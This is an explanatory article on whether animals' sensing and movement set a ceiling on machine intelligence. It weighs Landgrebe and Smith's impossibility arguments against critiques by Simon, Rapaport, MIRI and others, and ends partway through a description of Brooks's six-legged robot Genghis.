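# Do the senses and movements of animals set a ceiling on machine intelligence?

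## The claim that animal performance limits machine intelligence

A honey bee can fly several kilometres from its hive, find flowers and return home. Computers beat the best human chess players decades ago, yet engineers have struggled to build a machine that moves through a meadow or a busy street as an animal does. Some writers take this difficulty as a sign of a ceiling, a level of ability that machines could never pass. A few of them conclude that people need not fear superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence far above the human level across most kinds of thinking. Their critics answer that the limits on animals come from flesh, size and evolutionary history, and that engineered systems need not share them.

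The debate is about sensorimotor performance, or how well an animal or machine senses its surroundings and moves in response. People make three different claims about it, and evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to the others.

### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version of the claim comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2021), who argue in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* that no machine will have even the intelligence "possessed by bees and other arthropods" (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs). They reason that the intelligence of a mammal or a person must then be out of reach too. Their reason, in brief, is that living surroundings keep changing in ways that no mathematical model can capture. They allow that suitable methods might arrive some day, but only if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally.

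Another version of the claim holds that intelligence depends on the body, so a mind can improve only as far as its senses and movements improve with it. François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network software, came close to this in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes much of the essay. Chollet asks the reader to imagine a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. It might never learn to use its eight limbs, because the human brain has built-in expectations of grasping hands and eyes on a moving head. If intelligence is bound up with particular senses, a particular environment and a particular upbringing, then improving the brain alone will not raise it indefinitely,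 just as a faster conveyor belt will not by itself raise a factory's output. Growth would need a "co-evolution of the mind, its sensorimotor modalities, and its environment".

But Chollet is arguing against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, until machines far surpass people within a short time. He does not say that machines must stay at or below the level of animals, and he expects civilisation as a whole to produce superhuman AI eventually. His principle would imply a ceiling only if the senses and movements of machines could never surpass those of animals, which he does not claim.

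The remaining version of the claim rests on physical limits, the bounds that the laws of physics set on any device, living or built. If the eyes, ears and muscles of animals already work close to such limits, a machine might match an animal but would have little room to do better. This is the only version that places the ceiling at the level of the animals themselves. It is a natural idea given how sensitive an insect's antennae are, but nobody seems to have defended it at length as a thesis about AI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a related argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), that any thinking machine will have to obey physical law, including the speed of light and the uncertainty principle. But Walsh adds that the limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than the biological and chemical limits on a brain. Limits may also emerge from complexity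 itself, as the size of a primate's brain seems to restrict the size of its social group. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near such a limit, and little reason to think that the limit must lie far above it. This agnostic position concerns thinking rather than sensing and moving.

### "Cannot", "has not yet" and "will take long"

Much of the dispute mixes up three similar claims: that machines cannot do what a bee does, that they have not done it yet, and that they will need a long time to do it. A single working machine would refute the first. The second describes machines at a particular date, so it may become outdated. The third requires an estimate of the rate of progress, which writers on bees seldom give.

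In *Bee-level intelligence*, a short blog post from October 2017, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire listed what bees do: fly, avoid obstacles, find flowers, tell other bees where the flowers are, and fight off invaders. He said he knew of no software with that kind of intelligence, and added that bees do not routinely get confused and nobody has to debug them. Lemire presumably thought machines could reach this level, since he wrote "We are not there yet, I think" and said he was looking forward to bee-level intelligence as the next step. His comparison is still easy to misread as a claim that machines cannot match animals.

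Popular writing makes similar claims about other animals. An article in Mind Matters (2025), a site that often publishes scepticism about AI, praises the squirrel for remembering for months where it hid its nuts and for pretending to bury some to mislead thieves, all without a multi-billion-dollar data centre. The article adds that no squirrel has ever hallucinated an acorn. It is comparing squirrels with the language models of 2025, whose failings are not evidence of what a later machine could or couldn't do.

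Specialists can find serious faults in present methods and still reject the idea that animals set a ceiling on machine intelligence. In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) criticise robots that run on transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They argue that such robots need vast amounts of computing and training data, while an insect needs very little, and that the robots behave unreliably in situations unlike those they trained on. Their objection is to this method, and it leaves open the possibility that machines will equal the bee. Engineers cannot rerun the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the bee's brain, they argue, but can study the finished brain and copy how it works. Marshall has a stake in this approach through Opteran Technologies, a company that builds robot control systems modelled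 on insect brains, so some optimism about it is to be expected.

Chollet belongs mostly with the writers who say that machine intelligence will take a long time to build. He wrote of a process that involves countless people over timescales "we can barely comprehend". Of the writers so far, only Landgrebe and Smith seriously claim that it cannot be built, and even they mean that it cannot be built with anything like existing mathematics.

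### Why the bee

Bees feature in this debate because they accomplish a lot with a small brain. A bee's brain takes up just over one cubic millimetre and contains fewer than a million neurons. Nobody has counted its synapses, the connections between neurons. Lemire estimates about a billion, while Marshall and Barron infer fewer than half a billion from a wiring map of the fruit fly's brain. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by Lemire's figures, between 100 and 150 trillion synapses.

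A bee can fly without any practice, and after about twenty minutes of structured flight around the hive it can navigate its surroundings proficiently. When clouds cover the sun, it keeps its bearings using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) of Lars Chittka's *The Mind of a Bee* describes the waggle dance, which a honey bee that has found food performs in the dark of the hive. The bee runs in a line, waggling, then loops round and starts again. The angle of the run from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run is longer when the food is farther away. A bee that dances for a long time shifts the angle as the sun moves.

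Bees learn categories too. They can easily tell a square from a triangle when experimenters punish mistakes. Scientists believed for decades that they could not, because earlier tests carried no penalty for a wrong choice and the bees guessed fast. A failure on a test can reflect the test more than the animal or machine being tested. Bumble bees can also recognise by touch, in the dark, a shape they have only seen, and recognise by sight a shape they have only touched. The learning happens largely in a pair of structures called the mushroom bodies, where signals from the senses spread to some 170,000 cells and then converge on about 400 output neurons. Computer models of this circuit show more complex learning than its simplicity would suggest.

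How much of this is thought and how much is instinct remains in dispute. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, François Huber and two collaborators stopped bees from building combs downwards as they normally do, and the bees built upwards. When the experimenters put glass in the way, a surface bees dislike, the bees usually turned the comb before they reached it. That looks like foresight, but Astral Codex Ten's reviewer also describes feats that need none. When the air in a hive goes bad, more and more bees fan their wings, which Huber explained only by individual bees starting to fan at different levels of stench. The distinction matters less than it might seem for the question of a ceiling, because a machine that matched the bee's performance through fixed routines would still have matched it.

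Lemire had another reason for choosing the bee. A computer that fails to match a person may simply be too small. Lemire thought it fairer to compare transistors with synapses than with neurons, and in 2017 no computer had close to enough transistors to match the human brain's 100 trillion synapses. But the most powerful computers already had hundreds of billions of transistors, and Lemire strongly suspected that most ordinary computers had far more computing power than a bee's brain. If he was right, computers failed to match bees because people didn't know how to use the hardware. That lack of knowledge could last a long time, but it is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

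A machine that loses to a bee also looks stupid partly because we expect so little of bees. Losing to a grandmaster is less embarrassing because we already consider grandmasters geniuses. Freethought Blogs' *respect the intelligence of all living things* (2026) repeats a complaint, from an article about bee intelligence, that some people do not even realise insects have brains. The embarrassment of losing to a bee reflects how we rank abilities at least as much as it reflects what machines can do.

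### Brooks's standard and Moravec's paradox

The usual standard for judging whether a machine has reached the insect's level comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In a 1991 paper he described what is here called arthropod-level intelligence, the ability to move around in a changing environment while sensing it well enough for "the necessary maintenance of life and reproduction". Brooks offered it as a goal for engineers. His group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built insect-like robots with no internal model of the world, among them Herbert, which combined fifteen simple behaviours to wander through busy offices collecting empty drink cans. Landgrebe and Smith adopted the definition as a standard that they say no machine will meet. The standard usefully requires an open environment, one that nobody has fenced off or fixed in advance, so a self-driving car is a candidate and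 an enclosed airport train is not. But if reproduction is part of the test, every robot fails for a reason unrelated to how well it senses and moves. The sensible reading is that a machine must perceive and act as well as an animal needs to in order to survive.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, proved easier for computers than perception and movement. Hans Moravec, also a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to seeing and walking having evolved over a far longer period than abstract thought, an idea that Brooks also used. The paradox compares the difficulty of tasks, and a hard task may still be possible, so it does not establish a ceiling, though it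 is often cited in support of one. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence can rise only as far as bodily skill, since the computers that played checkers had no bodily skill at all. Chollet would answer that such programs are extremely specialised and so do not show intelligence in the relevant sense.

Moravec's paradox may not be true. In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had tested it. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, but researchers ignore the thousands that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and mostly avoid those that defeat both, such as reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to fit the paradox. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard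 example of a task easy for people and hard for machines until about 2012, when deep learning sharply improved object recognition. The main scientific ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec published his book.

### What the claim would mean for catastrophic risk

Landgrebe and Smith think machines that can never equal an ant will not overpower humanity, and they write, "We have no reason to fear artificial superintelligence". They reason that people who cannot build an arthropod-level AI also cannot build one that starts a chain of improvements ending above the human level, though they still expect many useful programs for narrow purposes. This inference assumes that a machine must match insect intelligence before it can reach human intelligence. Someone who doubts that assumption could accept everything they say about bees and still worry about a machine that reasons and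 plans better than people but moves worse than a fly.

Chollet's conclusion is milder, that AI will improve at a roughly steady pace without an intelligence explosion. MIRI's reply accepts that every mind needs some experience of its environment and is bounded by physics, but denies that either fact makes the bound low. MIRI questions why it should matter if an AI did need three days to learn to control an octopus's body. It is a fallacy to infer that something is harmless because it is bounded. The reply gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill someone standing next to it in a fireproof suit.

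Saying that machines have not yet matched animals offers much less comfort than saying that they cannot, because the first claim holds only until someone builds a machine that does. Narayanan thinks predictions of imminent superintelligence are mistaken, but he calls it false comfort to assume that robotics must improve slowly because it has been hard so far. He writes that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

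## The argument that not even a bee's intelligence can be engineered

Jobst Landgrebe, a German scientist who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue from mathematics and physics that a bee's intelligence cannot be engineered. Their 2021 paper starts from a definition of an agent and then contrasts two kinds of system. It reports no experiments on bees or robots. In a book published a year later, they reach a similar conclusion through a different argument.

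### What counts as an agent

Landgrebe and Smith define an agent as a man-made device that acts in an open environment based on what it senses there. An assembly-line robot does not meet this definition because its surroundings never change. A chess program presumably doesn't either, since it has no surroundings to sense. Landgrebe and Smith justify the definition by saying that a machine unable to cope with nature would be "less intelligent than the most primitive organisms".

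This definition is a decision about what to call intelligent. It causes no problems when the subject is bees, which have to fly about in the open, but it matters more when Landgrebe and Smith extend their conclusion to machines that might think well and hardly move. The definition excludes such machines from the start, so we can learn little about them from an argument about agents.

### Hutter's measure and the fruit fly

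AI researchers already had a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, and Landgrebe and Smith begin by attacking it. They take it from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

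Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

where V(π, μ) is the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which may not exceed 1.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
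- r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, numbers that signal how well the agent is doing. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in one environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million. Simple environments therefore count for most.
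- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea of an environment with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing 2 is right 81% of the time. An intelligent player would notice the bias after a while and switch to guessing 2.

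Landgrebe and Smith object that a predator directs its attention as it watches and follows its prey, and that the formula's "static variable μ captures none of this". They also say that adding up rewards step by step cannot reproduce the irregular pattern of rewards that even a fruit fly meets. As further evidence, they point to programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards much as the formula describes. Such programs do not adapt to natural surroundings as ants or termites do when they colonise a house. This was an observation about programs in 2021, so it does not show that such adaptation is impossible for a program.

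The complaint about the predator seems to misread the formula. The symbol μ stands for the rules by which an environment behaves, and fixed rules can produce constant change, as they do in chess. Legg and Hutter's agent chooses each action based on its whole history, and that action affects what it observes next. A predator does the same when it turns its head to keep a hare in view. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter's earlier statement of the idea, also explicitly includes randomly behaving environments in the set E.

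Landgrebe and Smith also misdescribe E, which in Legg and Hutter's formula contains every computable environment, however badly the agent does in it. They describe E as the set of environments with which the agent can cope, so AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, would face only positions from its own games. AlphaZero would do badly in nearly all computable environments, so the formula would give a narrow program a much lower score than Landgrebe and Smith suggest.

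The complaint about the fruit fly is better, because a sum is sometimes the wrong way to combine rewards, as a coin-toss game below shows. But a flaw in the formula would not stop anyone from building a bee, because nobody builds a robot by calculating Υ. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the measure is only a theoretical definition and is not suited to evaluating real agents directly. Landgrebe and Smith themselves put the formula aside at this point and turn to Brooks's standard.

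### Logic systems and complex systems

The rest of the 2021 argument depends on a contrast between logic systems and complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith define a logic system as an engineered system that has fixed variables and behaviour that a mathematical model can predict, and a complex system as one whose parts, variables and interactions keep changing. They class every machine as a logic system, including neural networks, because each network runs on a computer as an algorithm, however long. Their example is the language model GPT-3, which has about 175 billion adjustable numbers. They class every organism as a complex system, along with the weather and a busy street.

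Landgrebe and Smith compare logic systems with complex systems in three ways, beginning with their variables. A basic model of the Earth's orbit always needs the same variables, the positions and velocities of two bodies. A child who learns to walk, then to swim, then to play tag acquires new kinds of behaviour, and a model made before the child could walk has no variables for them. Physicists call the space of a system's possible states its phase space, so Landgrebe and Smith say a logic system has a fixed phase space and a complex system has a variable one.

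A process is ergodic if its long-run record is representative of everything it can do, so that samples from it are a fair guide. Technically, an ergodic system spends time in each region of its phase space in proportion to the region's size. Landgrebe and Smith's example is a piston in a steam engine. (A real piston spends longer near each end of its stroke, where it slows to reverse, but it repeats the same motion with every turn of the wheel, so a short record describes it well.) Their example of a non-ergodic system is a group of children in a playground. Patterns emerge in the children's play but can change at any moment for any number of reasons, and watching for longer will not reveal a law.

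The last difference is dependence on context. The solar system would behave the same way if it were a few light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri, which is more than four light years away. But a housefly's flight becomes erratic behind a window pane, and the fly never adapts to the glass.

The classification is less firm than it looks because the same object can belong to both classes. Landgrebe and Smith say in a footnote that a steam engine is a logic system when one considers how it drives a locomotive and a complex system when one considers the heat escaping from its boiler. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, classes the Chernobyl power station as non-complex in its regular state and as complex from the start of the power surge in April 1986. So whether a mathematical model is adequate depends on what someone wants to know about the object and how precisely. For example, an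 engineer can control the train's speed while ignoring the turbulence in the boiler.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematics can describe parts of a complex system, such as the cycles of breathing, heartbeat and sleep in an animal. This leaves open which parts of a meadow a machine would have to model to fly through it. Flowers stay in place for days, obstacles are solid, and gravity is constant. A bee has to deal with much of the meadow's irregularity, but not all of it, and Landgrebe and Smith do not work out how much in their 2021 paper.

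### From a changing meadow to no bee

The proof starts from the premise that an agent is an artefact, so someone has to design it, and design requires mathematical models. These models are deterministic, stochastic (dealing in probabilities) or a mixture of the two, and all of them need a fixed list of variables. A bee's surroundings are complex systems, in which that list changes, so any model of them will eventually be wrong, perhaps suddenly and by a lot, which rules out models that people write by hand.

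Landgrebe and Smith argue that models that learn from data will also fail, because training data must be a fair sample of what the machine will meet. A non-ergodic process yields no such sample, since there is "no distribution family to sample from". They add that engineers cannot set up a realistic series of rewards for a machine to learn from, because no model can generate one. For the same reasons, they think engineers cannot build a car that drives itself in dense traffic or a machine that holds a real conversation. They also deny that engineers could evolve an intelligent machine, since nobody knows how to reproduce evolutionary pressure. If even a bee's intelligence cannot be engineered, they conclude, neither can human-level intelligence or superintelligence.

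Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the reply that engineers often build things by trial and error, without any model. If such a device works, they say, then a model of how it works either exists or could exist. That may well be true, but such a model describes only the device, and their proof requires a model of everything the device will encounter. Their own example of a logic system that works in many places is the car, which runs on any terrain for which it was built. Its designers had to allow for slope, grip and uneven ground, but they did not need a model of every road.

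Their evidence about forecasting has a similar weakness. They point out that weather forecasts are never accurate over longer periods and that the errors of such models grow exponentially with time. But a flying bee mostly needs to predict the next few seconds, when the errors are still small, and it then looks again and makes a new prediction. There is a similar problem with their observation that nobody can exactly model how harnessed honey bees learn by conditioning in a way that holds from one laboratory to another. This shows that an individual bee is hard to predict, but a machine could learn as well as a bee without behaving exactly like any particular bee.

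A simple coin-toss game is a counterexample to the claim about non-ergodic processes. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) describes a game in which the player starts with 100 points. Suppose heads increases the player's points by 50% and tails reduces them by 40%. The average over all possible games grows by 5% with every toss, reaching about 13,000 points after 100 tosses. But one head and one tail together multiply the points by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, ends up with about half a point. One can infer almost nothing about a single player's result from the average over many players, so the game is not ergodic. Yet it always follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

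The game shows that the complaint about the fruit fly is partly right. A fly has one life, and a policy that does well on average over many flies may ruin nearly all of them. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that rewards which multiply in this way are typical in biology and chemistry, and reviews three proposed strategies for learning from them. One is to transform the rewards. If the player counts the logarithm of the points, each toss adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the average becomes a reliable guide again. *Beyond expected value* (2025) presents a method that instead estimates the long-run growth rate directly from the rewards a program has received. So training is not impossible merely because the rewards are non-ergodic.

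Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that a playground poses a much worse problem than a coin-toss game, because the rule of the coin-toss game stays the same while the children may invent a new game. Methods that estimate a growth rate need a reasonably stable rate, so they offer little help in a wholly new kind of situation. But then the changing rules cause the trouble, and the appeal to ergodicity adds much less than the 2021 paper implies. The argument supports only the warning that good performance on past data does not guarantee good performance in circumstances the data did not cover. That warning applies to any learner, including a bee, whose own experience is also a small and unrepresentative sample of the conditions it could meet in a meadow.

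### Whether coping needs accurate models

The largest gap in the proof is the step from "nobody can model these surroundings accurately" to "no machine can cope with them". Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, examined this step in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), written for a symposium on Landgrebe and Smith's work. He reconstructs their reasoning as an argument about people, who cope with some complex systems that nobody can model accurately. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a computer could cope with these systems only by modelling them accurately, and conclude that the human brain is not a computer.

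Simon grants the claim about modelling for the sake of argument and asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and other people would, then people do not cope. Nobody can tell whether it will be raining on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. People rely on rules of thumb that usually work and sometimes fail badly. If "cope" means getting by in this imperfect way, then people do cope, but there is no longer any reason to think a computer would need accurate models to do the same.

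One of Simon's examples is the Watt governor, the device that kept steam engines running at a steady speed. It spins with the engine's flywheel, and when the engine runs too fast, centrifugal force moves its arms outwards, which reduces the steam supply. This requires no forecast of how the engine's load will change. The governor is predictable, and so a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's own criteria, but it corrects for disturbances its designer never predicted. A machine in a meadow could handle a gust of wind on the same principle.

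Simon writes about people and leaves bodily coping aside, but his question is even harder to answer about insects. The housefly, Landgrebe and Smith's own example, cannot cope with a window. Flies and bees meet many situations they cannot handle, and their species survive because they can handle most of what they meet. A machine needs to do no more than that to meet Brooks's standard. It would be unfair to require a machine to handle every new situation when no insect has done so.

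Landgrebe and Smith replied in the same symposium. They agreed that the argument as Simon states it is flawed, but said that it was Simon's argument and that their book contains nothing like it. They also rejected two of its premises. The first is that some complex systems cannot be modelled accurately, but this is their own central thesis, so rejecting it must be a slip. The second is that a brain which was a computer could cope only by accurate modelling. Their further reason for setting the argument aside was that human beings, unlike other animals, have no particular environmental niche, because human intelligence can deal with any subject in any place.

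The reply may protect the book, but not the 2021 paper. There Landgrebe and Smith do argue that an agent must cope with surroundings made up of complex systems, that nobody can model such surroundings, and that nobody can therefore build the agent. The claim about bees depends most on this last step, which fails because it relies on the assumption that coping takes an accurate model. The point about niches doesn't help either, since a bee has a fairly narrow niche.

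### The crow and the numbered argument of 2022

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith shifted attention from the surroundings to the brain and chose a cleverer animal. They write in the foreword that engineers will never (they stress "not ever") build machines that match the general cognitive performance of vertebrates such as crows. A machine that matched a bee would refute the 2021 paper but not the claim about crows.

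The foreword sets out the book's main argument in numbered steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, must have an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
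5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate them, and an AGI is impossible.

A second argument rules out the Singularity, the point at which an intelligence explosion escapes human control. A machine would first need to design a better machine and persuade people to help. Only an AGI could do this, so the Singularity is impossible if AGI is impossible.

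The book lists seven properties of a complex system, where the paper lists three. As in the paper, a complex system is non-ergodic and depends on context. It also evolves, gaining and losing parts, and how its parts interact depends on what kind of parts they are. It involves several of the basic forces of physics at once, and it draws on an outside source of energy that keeps it from settling down. Finally, it is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later.

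The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion about AGI. The conclusion about crows doesn't follow, because all the premises concern people. It would need a parallel argument, with a premise that the only way to match a crow is to emulate a crow's brain. That premise is doubtful for the same reason as the human one. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, quotes a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin that people still don't understand feathers but can fly. Landgrebe and Smith do consider other routes to AGI in the book and reject them, but "the only way" is a very strong claim because it also covers inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

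### Copying one brain or building another

Simon thinks the steps about emulation conflate two aims. One is to build a copy of a particular brain, which would make all the choices its owner would make. The other is to build a new system of the same general kind. Meteorologists can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do, even though they cannot say exactly which houses a given hurricane will hit. Simon accepts that an exact copy of a brain may be impossible, at least when a person faces a hard choice with little to guide them. But that would not rule out AGI, which requires only another system with human-level intelligence.

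Simon adds a comparison with the electronic instruments of the 1980s. The SP-1200, a machine that hip-hop producers used for drum beats, forced every beat onto a coarse grid and so lost the fine timing of a human drummer. Producers still made music with it, so a sceptic would have been wrong to conclude from this lost timing that it could never make music. Likewise, to show that machines cannot be intelligent, one would have to show that what they leave out is necessary for intelligence.

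Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 reply does not address the difference between a copy of a thing and another thing of the same kind, but it does discuss a related example of Simon's, the Game of Life. In this game, each square of a grid switches on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. The rule is simple, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Simon uses the game to argue that an ordinary computer can run something very complex. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the program only imitates some of the output of a complex system, without becoming one. They say the same of ChatGPT, whose answers resemble those of an intelligent person.

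The argument may be right about what a system really is, but Brooks's standard is about what a machine does, so a robot with insides as orderly as a clock's could still meet it. The distinction between imitating a complex system and being one matters for debates about consciousness or about moving a person's mind into a computer, but it hardly matters for a ceiling on performance. Simon's objection therefore stands, and because nobody wants a copy of one particular bee, it is stronger for bees than for people.

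### Practical and logical impossibility

The remaining premise is that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something may be impossible with today's technology, as they say of controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses. It may break the laws of physics. Or it may be mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem, which would require a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. Landgrebe and Smith mostly mean the mathematical sense, and they compare the search for AGI to the search for a perpetual motion machine.

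Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith never supply a proof like the one about the halting problem, which assumes that the program exists and derives a contradiction. Their book instead surveys the existing kinds of mathematical model and finds that each falls short. This shows at most that nobody now knows how to model a complex system fully, and Rapaport points out that the book often concedes this with phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics". Landgrebe and Smith say that success would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either.

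Rapaport's other main objection is that a partial model may be enough. People act on incomplete knowledge all the time, and a creature that took in everything would be overwhelmed by detail. Human drivers are not perfect, so it seems odd to demand mathematical certainty from a machine. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

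In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith said that perfection plays no part in their argument, and remarked that Rapaport uses the word in some form 33 times. They deny that mathematicians can model any complex system well enough, and gave the example of a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. They also defended their use of a textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, from which Rapaport had quoted the statement that "complex systems are algorithmic". They answered that this refers to natural processes that follow laws people cannot work out, not to computer programs.

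As Simon reports, the book does not require a model to be perfect, only that its errors not matter for the purpose in hand. This test is reasonable, but it makes the book's claim harder to prove. A general argument about complex systems is no longer enough, because which errors matter depends on the task. The book would have to show that every possible approximation is too poor for a given task, such as flying through a meadow or finding a flower. Simon mentions two American space missions that succeeded by approximation. One struck an asteroid 160 metres across, about 7 million miles away, and changed its path, though nobody can write down an exact general solution for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity. A meadow is much less regular than space, so the missions prove nothing about bees, but they do show that a model can be adequate without an exact solution.

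Landgrebe and Smith also seem not to notice how much their reply concedes. They say the restriction comes from human mathematical skills, which are probably limited for biological reasons and can describe only regularities. That would be a fact about people, not a theorem like Turing's. It might be true, and Rapaport's essay doesn't show that anyone will ever model a brain. But the reply doesn't answer his main charge, that they have shown a practical difficulty and called it a logical one. Their comparison with perpetual motion fails for the same reason, since a perpetual motion machine would break a known law, and they have named no law that a robot bee would break.

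### The second edition

ChatGPT and *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* both appeared in November 2022, and the publisher soon asked for a new edition of the book. While preparing it, Smith wrote that "Nothing has changed in our arguments". The second edition (2025) makes the same core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics. According to a list of the changes, Landgrebe and Smith also extend their case to large language models, reject the idea that we might be living in a simulation, and propose replacing the term "AI ethics" with "ethics of human uses of AI".

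The addition most relevant to animals concerns practical knowledge, which is knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is true. Smith draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's description of how novice radiologists gradually learn to see structures in an X-ray image while an expert talks about them. They acquire a skill that no list of rules contains. Smith concludes that an AI built on a purely rational picture of knowledge will not come close to human achievements that depend on picking up many clues at once and adapting on the spot. A bee's skill in flight would presumably be practical knowledge too.

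This objection has force against programs that follow written rules. But a neural network can learn a skill from examples without anyone first putting the skill into words. To exclude trained networks as well, Smith must rely on the older claim that representative examples of a complex system's behaviour do not exist. Smith applies that claim to every human conversation, but also lists producing and interpreting language among the tasks at which AI has already succeeded. If both statements are true, a machine can learn a task without representative data, and the 2021 argument against trained models loses its main support.

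## The argument that intelligence depends on a body and its skills

Rodney Brooks, whose standard for insect-level intelligence Landgrebe and Smith borrowed, agrees with them that moving around in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence. But he has spent about forty years building machines to do it. His argument is about which parts of intelligence will take engineers longest, and therefore where they should start. François Chollet also ties intelligence to the body, but he does so to argue that a machine could not make itself more and more intelligent just by improving its own brain.

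### Brooks's argument from evolutionary time

In the 1980s most AI researchers wrote programs that reasoned with symbols standing for things such as boxes and bananas. They assumed that somebody else would eventually connect the symbols to cameras and motors. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed starting with sensors and motors and leaving abstract thought for later. In his view, an intelligent system has to draw all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals in physical action. He answered critics who kept listing things his robots could not do by writing that it would be unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess.

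Brooks supported this order of work with a timetable of life on Earth, which he also used in his better-known 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*.

| What appeared | Years ago, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million |
| Insects | 450 million |
| Reptiles | 370 million |
| Mammals | 250 million |
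| Primates | 120 million |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
| Agriculture | 19,000 |
| Writing | Less than 5,000 |
| Expert knowledge | A few hundred |

Palaeontologists would now change some of these dates, but the pattern would remain. About 87% of the history of life had passed before the first insects appeared, and farming began only within the last 0.0005%. Brooks inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability he also used as his standard for insect-level intelligence.

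Brooks expected the objection that evolution might have sped up because it had hit upon symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and start with symbols. He answered that robots built on symbols performed worse than robots built his way, because the symbols did not match what the robots' sensors and motors could deliver.

That may have been a fair comparison of the mobile robots of 1990, but it applies only to machines that have to move. Language models have since become fluent by learning from text, without a body, and have proved new theorems. Their success fits Brooks's claim that reasoning is easier than moving, but counts against his further claim that reasoning has to be built on moving and sensing.

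### Genghis and layered control

Genghis, a robot that Brooks's group built in the late 1980s, shows what he had in mind. It had six legs, weighed about a kilogram and was 35 centimetres long. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to lift it. The robot could measure the force on each motor and the tilt of its body, and it carried two whiskers and six infrared sensors. It had about 11 kilobytes of memory.

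Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, explains the control system, a network of 57 very simple programs. Each one has a handful of states, a few stored numbers and a timer, and it changes state when a message arrives or the timer runs out. Brooks added the programs in eight layers, and the robot worked after every addition:

1. Standing: two programs per leg hold its motors at set positions.
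2. Walking: one program tells the legs when to lift, either three at a time or one after another. A lifted leg swings forward by reflex. Another program adds up the angles of all six legs and nudges them to bring the total back to zero, so the legs on the ground push backwards and the body moves ahead.
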